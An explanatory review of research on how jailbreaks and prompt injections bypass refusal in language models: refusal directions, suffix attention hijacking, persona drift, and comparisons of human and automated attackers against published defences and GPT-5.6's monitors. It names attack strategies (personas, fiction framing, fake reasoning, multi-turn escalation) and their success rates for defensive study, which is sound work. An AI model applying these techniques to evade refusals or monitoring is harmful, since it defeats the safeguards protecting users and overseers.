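Later work has found that refusal involves more than a single direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions, each of which can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness, which they read at the request, and for refusal, which they read just after it. A jailbreak prompt can therefore stop a model from refusing even when the model still represents the request as harmful.

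That distinction helps explain why the success rates of jailbreaks in Ball and colleagues' results did not match how much they reduced the model's activity along a harmfulness direction. Most successful prompts did reduce this activity, as the researchers had expected because they suspected that jailbreaks work by making a request look less harmful to the model. But prompts that hid the request among poems or unrelated writing tasks reduced it the most without being the most successful. A persona called the "evil confidant" reduced it only slightly, yet succeeded on 97% of requests with Qwen1.5 14B. A model playing this character may represent a request as harmful and answer anyway, as competing objectives would predict.

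*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each. The directions for safety and content policy resembled each other more than they resembled those for requests that were too vague or beyond the model's abilities. Yet steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing too many harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core that all the kinds share, plus features specific to each kind that affect the style of the refusal.

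This work sorts refusals by their reason, not by the attack that overcomes them, but it affects how we should read the steering experiments. If different directions can have the same effect on behaviour, the success of one jailbreak's vector against another jailbreak is weaker evidence that the two work in the same way. The refusal process may also have several parts that a prompt could disrupt.

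### How a suffix draws attention away from the request

Arditi and colleagues studied how one machine-found suffix works by running a small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat, on 128 harmful requests by themselves, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. Activity along the refusal direction was high for the plain requests and for those with random strings, but with the suffix it fell to about the level for harmless requests.

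The researchers then examined the model's *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones and give some tokens more weight than others. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally gave most weight to the harmful request. With the suffix in place, that weight shifted to the suffix, and the heads contributed less to the refusal direction. The request must still have reached other parts of the model, because the model could answer it.

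The random strings are a good control because they show that extra text alone doesn't have the effect. But the experiment covers only one suffix on one small model, and Arditi and colleagues say it isn't a full explanation. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* takes a similar view of other suffixes.

A long persona prompt might work in a similar way. AIM surrounds the request with hundreds of words about a character, and the heads involved in refusal might give some of their attention to those words. Arditi and colleagues did not test hand-written prompts. A useful test would be to replace the persona with neutral text of the same length, just as they replaced the suffix with a random string.

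### Comparing seven attacks

*JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is the widest comparison of how different attacks affect a model's components. It is separate from Feng and colleagues' visual tool of the same name. The researchers tested seven attacks on five Llama and Vicuna models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and looked only at prompts that had succeeded.

They first trained probes on harmful requests and harmless versions of them, such as how to steal personal information and how to protect it. From about the tenth layer of Llama 2 7B onwards, these probes were almost always right. The researchers then applied them to the jailbreak prompts. In the last ten or so layers, the probes still classified three attacks as safe: DeepInception, ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon. They classified prompts from PAIR and the genetic AutoDAN as harmful by the final layers, even though these prompts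 had also worked. (The probes classified most attacks as safe in the early layers too, but they were less accurate there, so this means little.)

He and colleagues also looked for attention heads that push the model towards the words it uses to agree or refuse, such as "Sure" and "Sorry" in Llama 2 7B. One head contributed most to agreement and another to refusal. In the table, a value of 1 means the head is as active as it usually is on harmless requests, for the agreement head, or on harmful requests, for the refusal head.

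| Prompt | Llama 2 7B: agreement | Llama 2 7B: refusal | Llama 3 8B: agreement | Llama 3 8B: refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | 1.00 | −0.08 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 | −0.34 | 1.00 |
| GCG (token-level search) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| PAIR (attacker model) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Genetic AutoDAN (evolves human prompts) | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
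| GPTFuzz (evolves human templates) | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.87 |
| DeepInception (fixed template with a layered scene) | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| ReNeLLM (rewrites the request inside another task) | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| CodeChameleon (turns the request into code completion) | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.43 |

He and colleagues conclude that every attack weakens the refusal head and strengthens the agreement head, to different degrees. Their figures only partly support this. On Llama 2 7B, GCG and PAIR left the refusal head at full strength, and the genetic AutoDAN barely changed the agreement head. On Vicuna 7B, ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon left the refusal head at full strength as well. (The paper's text gives DeepInception's refusal value on Llama 2 7B as 0.9997, apparently a misprint for the 0.0997 in its table.)

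In the two models shown, DeepInception, ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon affected both heads strongly, while GCG and PAIR mainly increased agreement. This split doesn't depend on whether a prompt is readable. PAIR writes ordinary prose, but its results were almost the same as those of GCG's gibberish and very different from DeepInception's. PAIR and GCG did differ on Llama 2 13B, where the agreement head was at 1.00 for GCG and 0.55 for PAIR.

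GCG's high agreement score also partly reflects how agreement was measured. The researchers chose the agreement head in Llama 2 7B because it contributes to the output "Sure", and GCG searches for suffixes that make a reply beginning "Sure" more probable. A suffix that does this would probably raise activity in such a head.

The refusal results for GCG are harder to reconcile with Arditi and colleagues' finding that a suffix sharply reduced the output of the heads behind refusal. Arditi and colleagues used different models and suffixes, and studied eight heads instead of one. They also measured how much each head contributed to a direction, while He and colleagues measured how much their one head contributed to particular words. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement. GCG's suffixes may also not all work in the same way, since the search rewards only the opening of the reply.

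Successful attacks also differ in timing. Some prompts got an answer immediately, while others got a refusal followed by an answer. In one example of a delayed answer, from the genetic AutoDAN, activity in the refusal head was high for the first few words and then faded. With a DeepInception prompt, it stayed low throughout, as it does for a harmless request. Ball's and Kirch's groups calculated their vectors and probes from activations at the end of the prompt, so they could have missed changes that happen after the model starts to refuse.

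Across the five models, prompts that affected the two heads more also tended to score as safer on the probes, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. This suggests that the two measurements capture related effects. It doesn't show that the change in the heads causes the jailbreak, because the researchers recorded the heads' activity without altering it.

### Personas and the default assistant

A persona prompt could work through a separate mechanism, by changing which character the model plays. A model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, and developers then train it to behave as a helpful assistant. Lu and colleagues searched the activations of Gemma, Qwen and Llama models for the difference between this assistant and other characters.

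The researchers had three models answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters, and averaged the activations for each character. These averages varied most along a dimension that was similar in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were near one end, and ghosts, bards and other theatrical characters were near the other. The default assistant was almost at the first end. The researchers defined the *Assistant Axis* as the average for the default assistant minus the average for the other characters, which is another difference of means.

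Steering a model towards the assistant made persona jailbreaks less effective, and steering it away made them slightly more effective. When steered towards the assistant, the model usually did not refuse. For example, when an "eco-extremist" persona was asked how to disrupt harmful businesses, Llama suggested vandalism and cyber attacks without steering, but suggested a boycott when steered towards the assistant. Ball and colleagues' vectors mostly produced direct refusals, so steering a model towards the assistant is probably not the same as raising activity along the refusal direction.

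In one conversation, the user asked Qwen to play an information broker who deals in insider trading. Its activations started far from those typical of its assistant persona, and it gave unethical advice. Ordinary requests for explanations gradually brought the activations back toward that persona. When the user then asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs.

Distance from the assistant is only part of the explanation. When Qwen answered one question in character and then a harmful question, its position on the axis in the first reply correlated with its rate of harmful answers in the second at 0.39 to 0.52. Position therefore accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation.

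To limit how far a model could drift, the researchers set a minimum position on the axis, $\tau$. If $h$ is the activation and $v$ is the axis, scaled to a length of 1, the new activation is

$$h' = h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

where $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the current position. If $\tau$ is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds two units of $v$ and brings the position back to 5. If the position is already 7, nothing changes. This selectivity probably helps to explain how the method cut harmful answers by more than half without lowering the models' test scores. The drop also shows that position on the axis contributes to the success of many of these prompts, since the prompts themselves stayed the same.

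Lu and colleagues tested only persona jailbreaks. The comparisons of hand-written and machine-found prompts by Ball and by He predate the Assistant Axis, so they do not show whether a GCG suffix moves a model along it. If the same limit also stopped GCG prompts, a suffix might work partly by pushing the model out of its usual character. If it stopped only persona prompts, the two kinds of prompt would work differently at this stage, even if both eventually reduce activity along the refusal direction.

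The axis could also help in studying readable machine-written prompts. Tava's attacker used fiction far more often than personas. Lu and colleagues found that requests for a particular author's voice move the model away from the assistant, so a story might do the same even without assigning the model a character. A prompt that asks for a table or a summary might not move it.

### What similar wording implies

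Similar wording gives some reason to expect similar effects, because a model's activations depend on its input. In the two Vicuna models that Ball and colleagues studied, jailbreaks clustered partly by meaning in the activations. AIM was close to prefix injection (which in this version dictates a gleefully villainous opening), and prompts involving poems were close to those that hide the request among other writing tasks. These groups were less clear in the other two models.

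A reader can't tell which feature of a prompt the model responds to. Ji and colleagues' paraphrasing tests showed that exact wording can matter even when the meaning stays the same. A machine-found story might therefore succeed because of a few particular tokens, while a hand-written story with the same plot succeeds because of its fictional framing.

Prompts with different wording can have the same cause, as the transfer between AIM and GCG shows. Two prompts can also share one step and differ in another. A persona might change the character the model plays, and a suffix might draw attention away from the request, yet both might end in low activity along the refusal direction. Whether we call this one mechanism or two depends on which step we are asking about. The shared step may be enough to predict whether the model will refuse, but we would also need to know the earlier steps to explain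 why people and machines arrive at the same strategies.

None of these experiments compares a hand-written and a machine-found prompt that use the same strategy. Researchers could take a fictional setting found by Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN and a hand-written one, attach each to the same requests, and measure their effects on the refusal direction, the Assistant Axis and attention. They could then replace the fiction in each prompt with neutral text of the same length. If refusals returned for both prompts and the same internal measurements changed back, the fiction would probably be affecting the model in the same way. If refusals returned only for the hand-written prompt, the machine-found prompt would read like a human strategy but work for another reason.

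## What does each side find that the other misses, and what follows for defence?

Automated searches found the unreadable suffixes, while people use attacks that unfold over a conversation, which many searches cannot produce. Other differences often come from the rules of a search or contest, such as a limit on length. Which side does better in a direct comparison depends largely on how researchers count success. Training a model on known attacks can protect it well against similar ones, but attackers who adapt to a defence often get past it with a strategy already on the lists of known ones.

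### What each side can reach

Unreadable suffixes are the clearest example of what only a search would find. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note that GCG takes 500 steps, with 512 queries to the target at each step, to produce a suffix of 20 tokens. Nobody could make those 256,000 queries by hand, although anyone can copy the resulting suffix. When the students in Rome relied mainly on ready-made strings from earlier searches, they succeeded in 12 of 51 dialogues (23.5%). Giarrusso and colleagues report a lower rate for each of their seven families of hand-written strategies. The best family succeeded 17.2% of the time, and chance could explain the difference between that rate and 23.5%.

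That family includes the gradual approach over several turns, which worked in 12 of 36 dialogues when used alone. GCG, RAILS and Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN cannot find it, because each writes one block of text for one message. Attacker models such as AutoAdv's and GPT-Red can find it. However, Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn attacks and on jailbreaks, and they plan to add more.

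Length limits also affect which attacks each side finds. Many hand-written jailbreak prompts run to hundreds of tokens, so a search for a 20-token suffix could not produce them, however effective they were. Human contests can also favour short prompts. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest in which a successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used, with an extra $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge. Participants had good reason to cut any persona or backstory, so a lack of role-play in their attacks would be weak evidence that role-play doesn't work.

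A search also finds prompts that score well only because the scoring is flawed. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker had to make a model print a particular phrase. It learned to repeat the phrase many times, because models tend to echo repeated text. In an example from Wallace and colleagues, a model has instructions not to use Unicode symbols, and the attacker asks it to reply in Chinese. The automated check counts the Chinese characters as a violation, although few people would call this a security failure.

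Only weak evidence suggests that people have an advantage over automated search when an attack requires knowledge of the setting. Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON, a defence that runs a model twice and compares its actions to detect hostile instructions. Their automated search succeeded 76% of the time without details of how MELON works. When they gave it full details, it soon adapted to the design and succeeded 95% of the time. People in the contest did not know which defence they faced, if any, and still produced 69 successful attacks against MELON.

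There is little evidence that searches have found readable strategies before people did. Nasr and colleagues' search tried encodings, several languages, formats such as code and poems, and text disguised as system logs. The researchers noticed no completely new strategy, though they looked only "at a glance". GPT-Red's fake reasoning attack is a better candidate, but another group discovered it at about the same time.

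### Direct comparisons

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and reached success rates above 90% against most of the 12.

In 29 of the scenarios, both people and an automated search attacked the same targets. These were all prompt injections. More than 500 people took part in the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes. The search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite earlier attempts and could query the target up to 800 times per scenario. The results were:

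- all participants together: 100% of scenarios
- the best participant who tried all 29: 75%
- the automated search: 69%
- the two other participants who tried all 29: less than the search

The best person therefore beat the search by only about two scenarios, while the group beat it easily. The group result counts a scenario as broken if anyone succeeded, and up to about 500 people tried each one. If every attempt has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

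$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 200 attempts will succeed. Real success rates were often this low. For example, at most 2.4% of submissions succeeded against the six models protected by MELON.

The search had only one run per scenario. Nasr and colleagues say that its results varied a lot between runs and that several independent runs would probably help it considerably. But the group needed fewer queries than the search to reach the same success rate, so its advantage did not come only from making more attempts. Participants also spent different amounts of effort on different scenarios, which makes the individual scores hard to compare.

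OpenAI's comparison had the opposite result. Wallace and colleagues report that on scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest held in 2025, with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red had an average success rate of 84% and human attackers 13%. The human figure is close to what GPT-5.5 achieved with a single untested attack. The 13% therefore seems to reflect a typical human attack, whereas Nasr and colleagues' 100% reflects the best of hundreds. GPT-Red could easily beat the typical contestant and still miss scenarios that someone in a large group would break.

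Wallace and colleagues caution that the result does not make GPT-Red universally better than people, who may find scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. Their test could not have measured that advantage well, because the contest had already fixed the attacker's goal and where the hostile text would appear. A person's imagination might matter most in making those choices.

For jailbreaks, the closest evidence comes from tests of GPT-5.6 before its release in July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a search for *universal jailbreaks*, which work on many forbidden requests without redesign. The company used over 700,000 A100 GPU-hours on several kinds of automated search. The best jailbreak it found succeeded on 10.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks with the model's safeguards in place, and on none after OpenAI improved those safeguards.

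The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested the system over several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. These jailbreaks did not appear to reduce the model's abilities. Unlike ordinary attackers, the institute's testers could see the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor and the verdicts of its classifiers. OpenAI does not say how much of the testing was done by hand, so the result does not cleanly compare manual with automated attacks. But it does show that a very large automated search can leave jailbreaks for other testers to find.

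### Does training on known attacks protect against new ones?

Early attempts to block known strategies, such as Claude v1.3's refusal of role-play and OpenAI's late-2023 safeguard, did not stop other strategies or new wordings.

More systematic training did not solve the problem. Three of the defences Nasr and colleagues tested train a model on examples of attacks. One of them, Circuit Breakers, defends against jailbreaks, but an attacker trained by reinforcement learning got past it on 100% of the harmful requests. Another, MetaSecAlign, is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist prompt injections. The table compares it with other models and defences under a fixed attack, which is a standard template from the benchmark, and a search that adapts its attacks to the target.

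| Model and defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of fixed attack | Success of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, no defence | 57% | 35% | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign (Llama 3.3 70B with extra training) | 73% | 5% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard (a filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% |
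| GPT-5 Mini, no defence | 72% | 0% | 75% |

Training cut the fixed attack's success rate from 35% to 5% but hardly affected the search's. GPT-5 Mini looks perfectly safe when tested with the fixed attack, but the search jailbroke it three quarters of the time.

The attacks that defeated these defences were often familiar. Most of those against StruQ, the third of the trained defences, imitated system instructions. Another defence, RPO, adds a protective instruction that its designers had optimised against known jailbreaks to the prompt. Nasr and colleagues got past it 98% of the time. The example they print uses fiction, one of the oldest strategies on the lists, and asks for a document written by a character in a spy thriller.

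Nasr and colleagues compare these failures with earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed when attackers adapted. Models became meaningfully more robust only when training generated new attacks against the current version of the model, and then only against the kinds of attack used in training.

Wallace and colleagues found something similar in language models. They trained models against three kinds of attacker: one with fixed parameters, one with fixed parameters that could also test its drafts on the target, and one that kept learning as the target improved. The models trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on separate tests involving direct prompt injections.

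### How well GPT-5.6 resists attacks it has not seen

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red and held some back to test whether the model had learned more than specific examples. These tests covered only prompt injection. OpenAI trained the model on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also held back one dataset from each area, such as web search, and all prompt injections in agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of attacks in each test and up to 89% in the best one.

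This is good evidence of generalization, since the test attacks were harder than the training attacks and some came from an area the training had not covered. It is also far from complete protection. Other results were higher:

- GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of fake reasoning attacks, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1.
- It resisted every human-written attack from the 2025 contest, after the researchers corrected one grading mistake.
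- When GPT-Red made new attacks on the same contest's scenarios, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded.

The result on human attacks is the most relevant to rediscovery. GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks and resisted attacks that people wrote, so machine-made attacks evidently overlap enough with human ones to be useful for training. But people wrote the contest attacks for older models and could not revise them for GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could revise its attacks, although GPT-5.6 had already learned to resist its earlier ones. Neither test shows how GPT-5.6 would do against people who adapt their attacks to it.

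Low success rates per attempt can also add up. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the stronger injections succeeded about 3.8% of the time and notes that a sizable number would get through in hundreds or thousands of attempts. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 54% after 20 attempts and 98% after 100. Real attempts are not independent, because some scenarios may resist every attack, so these figures are probably too high.

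The improvement did not clearly extend to jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, did about as well as GPT-5.5 on a test of multi-turn jailbreaks based on OpenAI's internal red-teaming. The test covered the model alone, without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect it in use. OpenAI is still revising the test and calls the results directional. It had also used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train GPT-5.5, so the comparison does not include a model without such training. Still, scores on prompt-injection tests rose steadily over successive models, with no similar gain on these jailbreaks. Learning to ignore hostile text on a web page does not seem to teach a model much about refusing a user who gradually works up to a harmful request.

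### Can a defence cover the whole list?

If there are only a few strategies, developers could train a model against each one and cover most attacks. But if the lists only record what people and models trained on human writing tend to think of, a model could pass a test of every listed strategy and still be vulnerable to an unlisted one.

Some measurements suggest that defences benefit from covering the known strategies. GPT-5.6 resisted human attacks after training on machine-made ones. Giarrusso and colleagues tested whether their catalogue helps detect jailbreaks. They gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 dialogues in which students had successfully carried out a jailbreak, and asked whether the user was attempting one. GPT-5 recognised 65.9% of the attempts without the catalogue and 78.0% with it.

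That test probably overstates the benefit for new attacks, because Giarrusso and colleagues had refined the catalogue using the same students' dialogues. Even so, GPT-5 missed 19.8% of the attempts both with and without it. The test included no harmless conversations, so it did not measure whether the catalogue also caused more false alarms. When asked to name the techniques, GPT-5 identified on average only 26% of the correct families even with this fairly complete catalogue, compared with 22% without it.

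Other results support the concern about false assurance. GPT-5.1 had been trained against prompt injections, but almost all fake reasoning attacks still worked on it. The success rate fell only in later models, which OpenAI trained against these attacks. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* reports an experiment in which training a model on some kinds of unfinished text made it more vulnerable to most other kinds.

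Nasr and colleagues' search found no new strategies, but this does not favour either view. There may be few strategies to find, or Gemini, which wrote the attacks, may have kept to ideas from human writing even if many others would work.

The failures against familiar strategies are a problem for both views, which assume that a developer who knows a strategy can defend against it. RPO could still have failed to stop the spy thriller even if its designers had included fiction on their list. Defence depends on how far training on some examples of a strategy protects against other examples of it, and against other strategies.

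To test whether a model can resist strategies it wasn't trained on, researchers could remove every example of one strategy, such as fiction, from its training and then have people and automated search attack it with new fictional prompts. If the model resisted them as well as one trained on fiction, developers would have less reason to worry about gaps in their list of strategies. If it did much worse, they would need to find and cover each strategy separately. GPT-5.6's tests do not measure this, because OpenAI chose the held-out attacks by strength, dataset and area of use, not by strategy.

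### Testing and defending models

A fixed set of known jailbreak prompts is still a useful minimum test, since a model that fails it is clearly weak. But passing it means little, as the results for GPT-5 Mini show, so developers also need attackers who can see how a defence responds and adapt. Nasr and colleagues advise researchers to try to break their own defences by hand, and to release code that makes it easy for others to try. They want companies to give human testers full details of the defences, because an attack that fails only while the defence is secret may succeed later.

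Automated attackers are most useful when they keep varying their strategies. As Tava points out, an attacker that narrows to a few kinds of attack exposes the target to less of what it should learn to resist. Test reports should give the mix of strategies and the number of attempts along with the success rate. Otherwise, a falling success rate could mean either that the target has improved or that the attacker keeps repeating one idea.

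Developers can also check the model's answer as well as the prompt, which depends less on recognising the strategy. GPT-5.6's safeguards do both. For the two larger versions, classifiers also watch the model's internal activations and can pause a reply while another system examines it. In OpenAI's tests on difficult examples, the monitoring system had these detection rates:

| Subject | Prompts | Replies | Overall |
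|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

Checking replies caught slightly more than checking prompts, and the overall rates were higher than either. About one in five cybersecurity cases still went undetected, and attackers can adapt to a monitor too. Nasr and colleagues got past all four filters they tested, but they still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks as part of a larger defence.

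Any of these measures can also block legitimate use. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard reduced the search's success more than the other defences did, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 74% to 39%. A perplexity filter interferes much less with ordinary use and stops most gibberish prompts, but it does not stop readable ones. Wallace and colleagues report that training GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks did not affect its general abilities or make it refuse legitimate requests by default. A defence against jailbreaks framed as fiction would need the same kind of check on requests from novelists.

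Developers also have to keep testing after release. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute reported before GPT-5.6's launch, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.
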